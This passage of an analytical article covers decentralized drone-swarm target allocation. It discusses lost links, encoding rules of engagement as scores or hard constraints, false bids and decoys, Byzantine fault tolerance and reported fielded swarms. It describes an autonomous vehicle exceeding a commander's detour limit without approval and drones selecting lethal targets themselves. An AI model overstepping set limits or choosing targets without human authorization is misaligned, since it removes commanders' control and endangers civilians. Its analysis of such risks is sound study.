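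A drone that misses the meeting won't receive an order withdrawing its authorization, so the authorization would have to expire unless someone renews it, even if that sometimes stops a drone that is only late.

A relay can let a commander stop an attack between meetings. However, CBBA with Relays only predicts that a link will exist when a task begins, and the flight tests showed that early or late arrivals can make such predictions wrong. Enforcing a rule against attacking without a link would therefore require checking the actual link just before the attack.

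Chance contact is much less suitable for withdrawing an authorization. With fifteen contacts among ten drones in a mission of about 20 minutes, each drone averages three, and it may have none with a drone that has received the withdrawal. The emergency pool is also a problem for armed drones because it makes them more likely to leave their areas as a deadline approaches. If an authorization covers only a certain area, that limit would have to be a hard constraint that applies regardless of deadlines.

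## How do a commander's priorities and rules of engagement become scores?

An auction compares numbers, so a commander's priorities must enter it through the bids or through rules that remove options before bidding starts. Several people usually contribute to the utility function, the formula that produces the bids. The commander's staff give each target a value. Engineers choose weights that determine how much distance, fuel and risk count against that value. Lawyers and senior officers mark forbidden areas and write the rules of engagement, the orders on when units may use force. Someone must also decide how confident a drone has to be that it has identified a target correctly.

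In the method by Mammadov and colleagues, the drones share the targets' identities and values, but each drone knows only its own costs and chances of success. A commander who sees only a bid of 9 can't tell whether it is for an important target that is hard to reach or a minor one nearby.

### Priorities as exchange rates

Suppose a commander responding to a flood wants drones to check a hospital first, then a school, then a bridge. Someone has to convert this ranking into scores, such as 10, 6 and 3. If each kilometre of flight subtracts half a point from a site's score, a drone will choose the school whenever it is more than 8 km closer than the hospital. The drones therefore follow the commander's ranking only up to a difference in distance that the commander may never have considered.

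Every pair of weights sets an exchange rate like this. If a score falls by w₁ for each kilometre and by w₂ for each percentage point of risk to the drone, then to save one kilometre the drone will accept up to

**w₁ ÷ w₂ percentage points of extra risk**

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) gives a typical scoring formula for assigning defensive interceptors to incoming threats. The formula adds up distance, relative speed, threat priority and mission relevance, each multiplied by a positive weight, and the system looks for the lowest total. As written, this makes a threat with a higher priority number less likely to get an interceptor. Urgent threats therefore need low numbers, and an operator who didn't know this would reverse the commander's priorities.

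Autenrieb and Ostermann call such weights "brittle and scenario-dependent". They replace them with a large language model that receives the same data and returns an assignment. This removes the need for tuning, but the commander can no longer inspect beforehand how much one priority counts against another. The method also relies on a central coordinator with access to every position.

Another approach is to keep the ranking instead of adding up penalties, as Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) do with the rules for preventing collisions at sea in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. A ship's private aims, such as saving time, only break ties between options that do equally well on the rules. In seven test encounters with two to four ships, they could trace every broken rule either to a conflict with another rule of higher or unranked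 priority or to the lack of any manoeuvre that would satisfy it. They argue that changing a single weight in a weighted sum can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict and audit.

Drones in an auction could also compare bids on the most important factor first and use the next one only to break ties. But then a drone with a 91 percent chance of finding a survivor would beat one with a 90 percent chance, even if the first drone arrived an hour later than the second. Lercher and colleagues also allow rules that aren't ranked relative to each other. That doesn't work in an auction, where drones must always be able to determine which of two bids is higher.

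### A penalty against a prohibition

Suppose a drone can choose between an option worth 12 points near a protected building and one worth 6 points well clear of it. If the designer subtracts a penalty of 5 for being near the building, the first option still scores 7 and the drone chooses it. A hard constraint removes that option before the drone compares scores, leaving only the one worth 6.

A penalty of 7 would change this choice, but an option near the building worth 14 would still win. To work as a prohibition, the penalty must be larger than the value of any possible option. Someone who raises a target's value can therefore override the prohibition without knowing that the penalty exists.

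The same problem arises with identification confidence. Suppose a drone multiplies each target's value by its confidence that it has identified the target correctly. A target worth 20 at 60 percent confidence scores 12, and one worth 10 at 95 percent scores 9.5, so the drone chooses the more doubtful target. Requiring at least 90 percent confidence would rule that target out.

A drone can apply constraints like these without sending any messages, by not bidding on the forbidden option. But the constraints depend on accurate data. A forbidden area doesn't protect a hospital that is missing from the map, and a confidence threshold doesn't help if the drone assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

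Designers sometimes prefer penalties to absolute prohibitions. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) reserves "inviolable" for physical limits and treats legal and ethical norms as enforceable but not absolute, with sanctions for breaking them. This suits a traffic rule that a car may have to break to avoid a crash. If designers treated protected buildings the same way, an attack near one would be penalized but not ruled out.

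### When a cancelled task keeps winning

Suppose the designer used the penalty, and drone A has chosen the option near the building. After A loses contact with the commander, the commander cancels that option. Drone B receives the cancellation and deletes the option from its list.

In the next round of bids, A still scores the cancelled option at 7 and the clear one at 6, so it bids 7 on the cancelled one. When A and B come within range and exchange winner tables, A's table contains that bid and B's entry is blank. The highest bid wins, so B copies it, and the auction ends with both tables assigning the cancelled option to A. B's newer information has no effect because a blank entry looks the same whether the commander has cancelled the option or nobody has bid on it yet.

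A change in value can cause more trouble. If the commander lowers the option's value from 12 to 8, a drone like A that receives the update bids 3, while one that misses it still bids 7 and wins because it is using the old value. If each of ten drones has a 5 percent chance of missing the update, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them does.

Timestamps don't necessarily help, because an ACBBA drone puts the current time on its bid when it confirms it, even if the score is old. The drones would also have to record which version of the commander's priorities each bid uses, and pass on cancellations as separate messages. A would then drop its bid when it met B. Until then, only an expiry time or a rule against acting without contact could stop A from acting on that bid.

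### From written rules to machine-readable ones

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack an uncrewed aircraft's control system proposes before the aircraft can carry it out. The governor first checks the attack against a list of prohibitions and blocks it if it violates any of them. It then checks whether the mission's rules require an attack, and blocks it if they don't. Each rule includes a plain-language description, so the operator can learn why the governor blocked an attack. Officers can change the mission's rules for each operation, but changing rules that come from the law of war requires "two-key" permission.

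Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation with one aircraft. In one scenario, it blocked an attack on enemy troops at a funeral because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected an attack that would not damage either building but might kill people in the taxi.

It allowed this because a table set the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. At the highest level, even high damage was permissible. The governor therefore treated damage to the hospital as prohibited but deaths in the taxi as a harm to minimize. The team called the table's values purely hypothetical. They also assumed that the aircraft could identify targets accurately, which they acknowledged was a major assumption.

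Later work offers more general ways to write rules. The syntax in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses IF, THEN and UNLESS, along with deadlines that have a fallback. For example, IF a survey drone's permit for an area has run out, THEN it must obtain a renewal WITHIN 30 seconds, OTHERWISE it must leave. The fallback is useful when links are intermittent because the drone then has an instruction to follow if no answer arrives.

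Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "eventually", so that a rule can cover a whole flight. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains a version that also measures how well a vehicle meets a rule. For the rule "always stay at least 500 metres from the hospital", this measure, called robustness, is

**ρ = the smallest value of (distance − 500) during the flight**

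A flight that comes no closer than 520 metres has a robustness of 20, and one that comes as close as 480 metres has a robustness of −20. A planner can reject every flight with a negative value. If the designer instead adds the robustness value, ρ, to the drone's score, the rule becomes a penalty again. Logic can't entirely replace the utility function because it doesn't express which permitted plan is best, as *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes.

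Recent proposals apply machine-readable rules to military orders. *Policy Cards* (2025) includes an example for a drone mission-planning assistant that forbids autonomous attacks and requires escalation when the assistant designates a target. The example shows that the format can hold such rules, but not that a system obeys them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a legal officer review the rules of engagement and commander's intent before they run as software clauses. Some classes of attack would proceed only if the separate software controls of several officers all permitted them. The paper's example mission plan is for a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

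*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes software that blocks an AI model's actions if they lack prior authorization. It also describes weaker "contracts," under which a model whose output varies has to follow a rule only with a stated probability. If that probability were 99 percent for each decision and the decisions were independent, a swarm making 100 decisions would have a 63 percent chance of breaking the rule at least once.

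### A test with ten orders

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules in a simulation where drones and ground robots guarded a checkpoint with four gates. For each order, software picked the three rules worded most like the order and gave them to a language model, which proposed actions. The same model, with different instructions, then judged whether the actions complied.

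In a test of four small open models on ten orders, Gemma-2B handled all ten correctly. LLaMA-3.1-8B handled eight by its own verdict and seven under a stricter standard. One order, to send everything to the east gate at once, conflicted with a rule that every gate must keep at least one guard. Qwen-2.5-7B scored zero on rule-breaking orders, but the published percentages suggest that there was only one, so the test can't show how reliably any of the models refuses such orders.

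The design also has weaknesses as a safeguard. The model may never receive a relevant rule if the rule's wording differs from the order's, and a model that checks its own work may repeat its mistake.

### When the commander's intent meets a limit

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired outcome. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when their orders no longer fit the situation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical driverless vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the travel time.

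A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. Hepworth and colleagues compare this to the initiative commanders expect from human subordinates.

The vehicle treated the 5 percent limit as one it could exceed for a good enough reason. That may be right when a soldier could die waiting for a reply. In an attack, the same reasoning would give a drone more freedom whenever its link failed. Commanders would therefore have to say beforehand which limits still apply when a drone gets no reply.

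### Can people judge in advance?

The argument for encoding priorities is that people still make the judgments, only earlier. A commander who sets a value the day before has time to consult a lawyer, and others can read and challenge the number, which they can't do with a snap decision in combat.

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how states disagree about how far the main targeting rules allow reliance on autonomous functions. The United States and the United Kingdom hold that the rules allow heavy reliance, provided that decisions reflect human agency and humans remain accountable. On this view, people can make the necessary judgments well before the attack if the technology and circumstances allow. A few states and experts also see no legal obstacle in principle to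 programming weapons to compute elements of military advantage or expected civilian losses.

Other states and the International Committee of the Red Cross argue that these judgments depend on values and on the particular situation, so technical indicators can't replace them. Under IHL's rule of proportionality, expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and both can change quickly. A bridge may matter a great deal while enemy troops are approaching it and very little once they have crossed, and a nearby market that is empty at dawn may be crowded by noon. A numerical value that was reasonable when it was set can be badly wrong hours later, even after legal review. One common reading of the law is therefore that people must make these judgments reasonably close to the time of the attack.

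Bruun and colleagues also report from their workshop with 27 legal experts that users would have to give "numerical expression" to the values they attach to different factors. Any formula that adds civilian lives and the value of a radar station into one score implies how many lives the station is worth, even though a commander might refuse to say.

The case for encoding rules in software seems strongest when the rules can only remove options. An unnecessary prohibition may stop a lawful attack, but it can't cause an unlawful one by itself. An outdated target value, however, can lead to an attack that a person looking at the scene would refuse. Most of the workshop's participants similarly thought that, for the rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, software could represent doubt as an extra safeguard but shouldn't replace human evaluation.

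States also disagree on whether the limits on delegation are legal or technical. Better sensors might eventually overcome a technical limit, but they wouldn't change a legal requirement that a person make the judgment.

### Limits that apply to the whole swarm

Some limits apply to the total for an operation, so no drone can check them using only its own data. A New York Times investigation described such limits in human-directed Israeli strikes. According to Common Dreams, the paper reported that officers were authorized to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on junior fighters and minor sites. An order of 8 October 2023 also allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. An officer can check the limit of 20 for a single strike, but needs a running total of all strikes to check the limit of 500. ThePrint reported from the same investigation that the military removed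 a cumulative daily limit.

A swarm could keep such a total by adding expected harm to the winner table. But a drone that has missed some entries will calculate a total that is too low, so lost messages make the swarm more likely to exceed the limit. The problem is worse when the swarm is partitioned. Suppose the limit is 10 units and the swarm has used 4 when it splits into two groups. Each group calculates that 6 units remain. If both groups use all 6, the total reaches 16.

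Dividing the budget beforehand prevents this. Each of five drones gets 2 units, so their combined total can't exceed 10 even if every link fails. But then no drone can take a task that needs 3 units, even when the others have used none of theirs.

*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) addresses the same problem for robots in hazardous places, where one may have to enter a danger zone while the others stay safe. Its planner can start with equal shares of risk and then transfer unused risk to robots that need it. Alternatively, it can set a penalty for risk and let each robot weigh that penalty against a shorter route. Both approaches succeeded more often than the methods they were compared with, but the planner needs every robot's risk to check the total.

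Limits on probability are harder to divide among drones. *Distributed Chance-Constrained Task Allocation for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2012) extended CBBA to missions that limit the chance of the team's total score falling below the planned score. If a team of six drones may fall short 5 percent of the time, giving each drone a 5 percent limit would be too cautious, because a drone that scores better than expected can make up for one that scores worse.

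If the drones are alike and their scores vary independently along a bell curve, each drone's limit εᵢ follows from the team's limit ε and the number of drones N:

**z(εᵢ) = z(ε) ÷ √N**

Here z(ε) is the point on a standard bell curve that a result falls below with probability ε. z(0.05) is −1.64, and dividing it by √6 gives −0.67, which is z(0.25). Each drone can therefore plan with a 25 percent chance of falling short while the team's chance stays at 5 percent.

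Ponda and colleagues simulated six drones of two types with 60 tasks. The drones did about as well as a central greedy planner when a similar adjustment was made, but without it they took much less risk than the limit allowed and scored lower. A follow-up paper, *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2013), improved on this by using the planner's information about how each drone's scores vary.

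This reasoning doesn't carry over to civilian harm, because an attack that harms nobody doesn't make up for one that harms several people in the way a high score can make up for a low one. Fixed shares are safer during a partition, although they may leave some of the budget unused. They depend on accurate estimates of harm. If every drone uses the same outdated count of people in an area, they may all underestimate the harm, and the swarm can exceed its limit even though each drone stays within its share.

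## Can false bids, compromised drones or decoys steer the assignment?

An auction between drones works only if the bids are true, and they can be false for three reasons. An outsider may send messages in the name of a drone in the swarm. A genuine member may report falsely because it has a fault or someone has taken control of it. A decoy, such as an inflatable vehicle, may lead uncompromised drones to report a target to the others that isn't there. All three can steer the assignment, and a defence against one may not work against another. A survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), lists missing authentication and a lack of guarantees against false members among the known gaps in multi-robot task allocation.

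### Why one high bid is enough

CBAA's rule that the highest bid wins works well when messages are lost, but it also lets a false bid spread to every winner table if that bid is higher than every honest one.

Suppose a third drone, C, joins A and B and bids 1,000 on both of their survey sites. A and B withdraw, but C flies to neither site, so nobody surveys them even though every table shows an owner. A units error in C's software could cause this without any malice. The other drones can't easily remove the bid, because in Lott and Honary's version of CBAA a release message clears only the claim it refers to and can't erase a stronger one. This rule protects C's false bid as well as the bids of honest winners.

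*Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (Wang, Hudack and Mou, 2021) simulates a false member that joins a CBBA auction in round 3, makes huge bids on every task and leaves in round 8. The swarm's total reward fell to zero and stayed there after the false member left, because its bids were still in the tables. In the paper's own method, the iterated auction-consensus algorithm (IACA), drones add at most one task at a time and bid afresh on all tasks in every round. Under the same attack, the reward stopped growing while the false member was present and resumed growing once it left. Without an attack, the two methods earned almost the same reward.

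IACA therefore limits how long the damage lasts but doesn't prevent it. It also needs the drones to stay synchronized, and bids must reach the whole swarm before any drone adds a task. Horaira's expiring claims should also clear the bids of a drone that has left, but a false member that stays can keep renewing its own.

### Reaching agreement despite a false member

A false member can also tell different drones different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when the honest members of a group can still agree. Their example was an army with traitors among its generals, and computer scientists now call a component Byzantine if it may misbehave arbitrarily, through a fault or an attack.

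Suppose drone A tells B and C which bank of a flooded river to search, and both must search the same one. B hears "north" from A, but C reports that A told it "south". Either A sent conflicting orders or C is misreporting. If C is misreporting, B should follow A's order and go north. B can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to go north in both. By the same reasoning, C has to go south if A told it "south". So if A sent conflicting orders, the two honest drones end up on opposite banks.

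A fourth drone, D, solves the problem. A sends its order to the other three, they tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If D misreports, B and C each still have two true reports against one false one. If A sends conflicting orders, the other three are honest and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group of n members that uses unsigned messages can tolerate f Byzantine members only if

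**n ≥ 3f + 1**

Ten drones can tolerate three false members, but nine can tolerate only two. The number of messages also grows quickly. With Lamport and colleagues' method, four drones need nine messages to agree on one order, while ten drones that must tolerate three false members need 3,609, because they also have to report what they heard about each other's reports. Later methods need fewer messages.

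The method assumes that every message arrives and that a drone notices when one is missing. Drones can't tell a broken link from a faulty drone, so broken links count toward the limit of f faulty drones. With the minimum of 3f + 1 members, the method also needs every pair of drones to communicate directly, although Lamport and colleagues mention a newer algorithm that needs fewer links.

A partition can leave a group with more Byzantine drones than it can tolerate. If ten drones with three Byzantine members split into two groups of five, each group can tolerate only one. One group must contain at least two, so it loses its fault-tolerance guarantee, and its honest members have no way of knowing.

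Digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, let honest members expose contradictory orders. If A signs both "north" and "south", B and C can show each other the two orders and fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, honest members can agree however many members are false, provided that the honest ones can reach each other without relying on a false one to relay messages. This condition also fails when the network is partitioned.

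Neither version would stop C's bid of 1,000. If C sends the same bid to everyone, the honest drones all agree on a false number. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solution guarantees only that everyone uses the same input, which may still be meaningless.

### Checking the sender

Signatures are most useful against outsiders, because a compromised drone can put a valid signature on a false bid. If each drone has its own key, an outsider can't bid in its name, and someone who captures one drone can impersonate only that drone. If the whole swarm shares one key, that person can impersonate every drone. Messages also need a timestamp or serial number so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.

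A radio signal carries some evidence about its sender. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that accounts for how confident each robot is in this evidence about its neighbours. The paper proves that the protocol can withstand any number of malicious robots under mild assumptions, but designers have to trade better coordination against faster execution.

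In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (2022), a central computer used radio signals to judge whether each message came from a distinct sender. When malicious robots were in the majority, it still got a yes-or-no question wrong about 30 percent of the time. That is better than guessing, but the error rate would be far too high for deciding whether to attack. The check also seems better at catching one radio that poses as several drones than at catching a hijacked drone that uses its own identity.

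### Checking whether a bid is possible

Drones can also reject physically impossible bids. Under the earlier scoring rule of 20 points minus one per minute of flight, a drone that is five minutes away at top speed can't honestly bid more than 15, so the others can ignore a bid of 1,000 without sending any extra messages. This works only if they know the scoring formula and the bidder's true position, because a drone that falsely claims to be above the site can still bid 20.

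In a simulation using San Francisco taxi data, adding one vehicle that falsified its position and ignored its assignments destabilized a passenger service with 35 honest vehicles (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026, *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*). *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) describes how such vehicles also cause the planner to keep moving honest ones from one request to another.

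Francos and colleagues combined two defences, one that used signs of GPS interference to estimate whether a reported position was reliable and another that tracked whether a vehicle completed its tasks. The position check often worked sooner but was weaker against small falsifications, while the effectiveness of the task check didn't depend on their size. Together they left the fewest false vehicles in service and kept costs lowest, while removing few honest vehicles.

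Removing the false vehicles didn't immediately repair the service. With 35 honest vehicles, barely enough to meet demand, a planner that looked only ten minutes ahead could stay unstable even with monitoring. Recovery was easier with 49. The system also relied on a central server and on position evidence independent of the vehicles' own reports.

Other drones can help check a drone's reported position. *HoLA Robots* (2023) found in simulations that a central controller relying on robots' reports of their own positions missed nearly all forbidden detours. Detection improved when robots also reported seeing each other, especially in crowded spaces, but drones spread over several kilometres would see each other much less often. *Enhancing the resilience of UAV networks against GPS spoofing* compares reported positions with distances estimated from radio signal strength, and lowers the reputation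 of drones whose reports don't match the estimates.

In an auction, discarding any bid that is far from the rest can remove the best one, which often stands out because one drone happens to be next to the site. Discarding outliers can work when drones all measure the same thing, such as the temperature of a lake. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online* (2025) similarly notes that several methods for resisting false members in consensus problems don't apply to resource allocation, where the participants' shares depend on each other.

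### Redundancy and reputation

Spare drones help when members fail. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated searches, swarms of eight drones kept a mission success rate of 93 percent with a quarter of the workforce degraded. But unlike a failed drone, which usually stops claiming tasks, a false member may keep claiming them. To catch it, another drone has to check tasks that the false member has reported as finished, which takes up flying time.

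Reputation systems use past behaviour to decide which robots to trust. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), robots that observe misbehaviour send signed accusations through the network. Misbehaving robots can accuse honest ones, so an accusation alone doesn't prove which of the two is at fault. But if honest robots accuse only misbehaving ones, every accusation involves at least one misbehaving robot. Each robot runs a matching calculation on the accusations to decide which robots to ignore. Robots need the same accusations to be sure of reaching the same decision, so two halves of a partitioned swarm could ignore different robots.

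An unreliable network can also damage an uncompromised drone's reputation. Francos and colleagues acknowledge that lost communications, congestion and hardware faults can look like deliberate failure to do a task. Their system removes suspected vehicles permanently, so a swarm whose drones regularly drop out of contact could lose working drones. Reputation is also a weak safeguard against attacks, since a drone with a perfect record can still send a false report about a target.

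### Paying to be heard

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, used a shared ledger to penalize false reports. Many machines keep such a ledger jointly, so no single one can change it unnoticed. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share was white. Each robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the ledger rejected estimates that were too far from the others and paid tokens for those it accepted, so robots that kept reporting falsely ran out of tokens.

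In tests with 24 real robots, up to nine always reported that no tiles were white, though 25 percent were. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Nine is more than the seven that the 3f + 1 condition allows in a group of 24. The result is still consistent with the theorem because the ledger uses signatures and the false robots lied about the floor without sending conflicting versions of the ledger.

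With this protection, the swarm took longer to settle on an estimate when there were more false robots. In simulations with 120 robots, each robot sent about 72.5 megabytes over ten hours, which their short-range Wi-Fi could handle easily but a long-range radio link might not. Some honest robots also lost out because their early estimates were inaccurate. Strobel and colleagues say that smarter false robots could get around their simple rules.

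The swarm could work with sparse contact, and temporary partitions eventually resolved. But a majority of the robots must agree on the ledger's state. If a swarm splits into two equal groups, neither has a majority, so neither can finalize the ledger until they meet again. Unlike a floor, a target might change in the meantime.

Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *A Blockchain Framework for Equitable and Secure Task Allocation in Robot Swarms*, applied the idea to dividing tasks. Their 15 simulated robots chose between locating landmarks and exploring open space, and placed deposits on their reports. Up to four malicious robots had little effect on the accuracy of the landmark map, but they delayed the discovery of landmarks because robots used unverified reports of open space. Zhao and colleagues write that verifying all these reports could reduce the problem but would "drastically reduce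 efficiency". Their approach assumes that malicious robots hold no more than a third of the tokens.

### When honest drones see the same decoy

None of these ledgers or signatures can expose a decoy, because authentication only proves which drone made a report. A drone that mistakes a decoy for a real vehicle is still a genuine member of the swarm, with a valid signature and a correct position. Its bid may even accurately reflect the value of attacking the vehicle it believes is there.

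Having other drones check a target helps only if they are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three drones has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a decoy for a real vehicle. If their errors are independent, there is a 2.8 percent chance that at least two are wrong. If all three run the same recognition model and the decoy exploits a weakness in it, they will tend to be wrong together, so the chance stays close to 10 percent. Their agreement then makes a wrong identification look well confirmed. The same can happen with a civilian truck that the model mistakes for a military one.

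Reputation systems can make this worse. If one drone has a thermal camera and correctly reports that the vehicle has no warm engine, its report is the outlier. A rule like the one in Strobel and colleagues' experiment would reject it and reward the drones that were fooled.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) calls for research on requiring agreement from independent sensors and on recording where each claim came from. Recording the source matters because two drones that pass on a third drone's sighting add no new evidence. Independence could come from different types of sensor, different viewing angles or separately trained models, though models trained on similar images may still share weaknesses. A person who looks at the video may notice something the models miss, but this requires a link with enough capacity to carry the video.

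### When the network can't carry the checks

Suppose a drone must get two others to confirm a target before it attacks, which takes two requests and two replies. If a quarter of messages are lost at random, all four arrive on the first attempt only 32 percent of the time. Retries improve the odds but take time.

Designers have to decide beforehand what a drone does when a check can't finish, just as they do for lost contact. If the drone goes ahead, a bad connection disables the defence. If it waits, one false member can hold up the task by staying silent. Waiting is much easier to justify for an attack than for a survey.

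A drone can reject impossible bids and enforce hard constraints, such as forbidden areas, without extra messages, so these protections still work when the network splits. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* proposes using fast checks to enforce hard constraints on a robot's movements, while slower AI models review its behaviour less often. A correctly mapped forbidden area can keep a drone away from a hospital even when every other drone has confirmed a false target there, as long as the drone knows its own position.

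## How much do the swarms now in use and on trial decide for themselves?

Researchers have tested most of the allocation methods described so far only in simulations or on research robots. Armies and manufacturers describe their swarms more loosely. When they call a drone "autonomous", they may mean that it flies itself, recognizes vehicles, picks one to attack or strikes without human approval. Four questions help separate these meanings.

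1. Who chose the kind of target, such as tanks or radar vehicles?
2. Who chose the individual target?
3. Who matched drones to targets?
4. Who chose the moment of attack?

The auctions in earlier sections deal only with the third question, how to match drones to targets. A swarm can do this matching while people decide everything else, and a drone flying alone can choose its own target without any matching.

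### Five aim points and one button

Auterion, a German-American company, sells software that lets drones from different makers fly as one group. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg watched a demonstration on a Maryland farm, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) carries her report in Ukrainian. The operator used five small quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, to attack a working Cold War tank. He or she zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera, marked five patches on the tank and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on to its patch, and hit the tank one after another.

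The operator chose the kind of target, the specific tank and when to strike. There are 120 ways to pair five drones with five aim points, and it is unclear from the report whether the operator or the software chose the pairing.

Assigning each drone its patch before the final approach suits a poor radio link. Once a drone has locked on, it needs no more messages, so a bid lost in transmission can't send two drones to the same patch. But if one drone crashes, the others can't take over its patch without a new assignment.

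Auterion had already used explosives in a test in January 2026 at Camp Blanding, Florida, where one operator sent three drones against three inflatable tanks. According to Auterion (2026), the operator assigned objectives and authorized the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation, spacing and final guidance. Assigning objectives could mean giving each drone its own target or giving the group a list of three. Auterion says service members observed the test, but a version of the announcement in Defense and Munitions says they conducted it.

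According to Auterion (2025), ten drones from three makers were "guided by human operators" in an earlier demonstration in Munich. *Auterion Announces New Drone Swarm Strike AI* (McNabb, 2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, making a stronger sales claim, that the system "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats". In Maryland and Florida, however, the operator set the priorities. Meier told Bloomberg that a human commander always checks a target found by AI before allowing a strike, but that the technology could already run the whole process without human involvement.

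### Combat use in Ukraine

Lone operators still fly most small attack drones in Ukraine one at a time, Resilience Media notes. Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes there, and that AI helped identify the target in hundreds of them. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Bloomberg they couldn't comment. Even if Meier's numbers are right, these drones strike individually, so they provide no evidence about how a swarm divides targets.

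Many of Ukraine's drones have a target lock. An operator finds and marks an object, and the drone follows it until impact even if jamming cuts the link. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) summarizes a Business Insider report in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained this. Zhluktenko stressed that the operator still makes the final choice of target.

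The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported in September that AI-powered drone swarms had entered the battlefield there too. Small groups of drones run software from Swarmer, a US-based startup, and according to *Drone Swarms Go to War* they "decide among themselves which will attack first and when".

In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who write that they develop such systems, give people a larger role. They say software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator then confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Both accounts could be true if the operator approves the target and the drones then set the order and timing of their attacks.

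A designer might put location, payload and chances of survival into a bid, but a computer in the command centre could compare them just as well, and neither account says where the calculation takes place. Fink and Westlake also report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They don't say how many of these involved several drones sharing out targets, so the number doesn't show how widely swarm attacks are used.

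### Drones that picked their own targets

More detail is available on a January 2026 trial at Karlskoga, Sweden, in which a drone chose its own target, though the trial involved only one drone. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

*Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), InternetUA's summary of Amir's article, reports that after people set the limits of the mission and started it, the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never stepped in.

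The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the AI. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that the drone uses a weighted formula to score everything it has detected, with criteria that people can change for each mission. If something with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. People therefore influence the choice through the weights, but they don't choose the vehicle. As in an auction, the weights may trade one criterion against another in ways people didn't intend.

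The accounts don't fully match. Scaleout describes a mission without a network connection and names a different aircraft from press reports, so it may be describing another flight. Scaleout is part of the defence company BAE Systems Bofors's ALMA drone project, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), but BAE Systems Bofors didn't mention the strike in its press release about the event. Scaleout lists handing targets between drones as a next step, so its trial didn't test target assignment within a swarm.

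Weapons that select individual targets aren't new. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, although its designers choose the type of target in advance.

Two reports also describe such choices in combat, both from interested parties. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove Russia lets AI select the final target.

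The other report involves a group. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the attack as a one-off in which the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If the manufacturer is right, people left the choice of individual targets in combat to the drones. The drones may still not have divided those targets among themselves, because each could have attacked whatever it saw without exchanging messages with the others.

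### From CODE to the Autonomous Warfare Command

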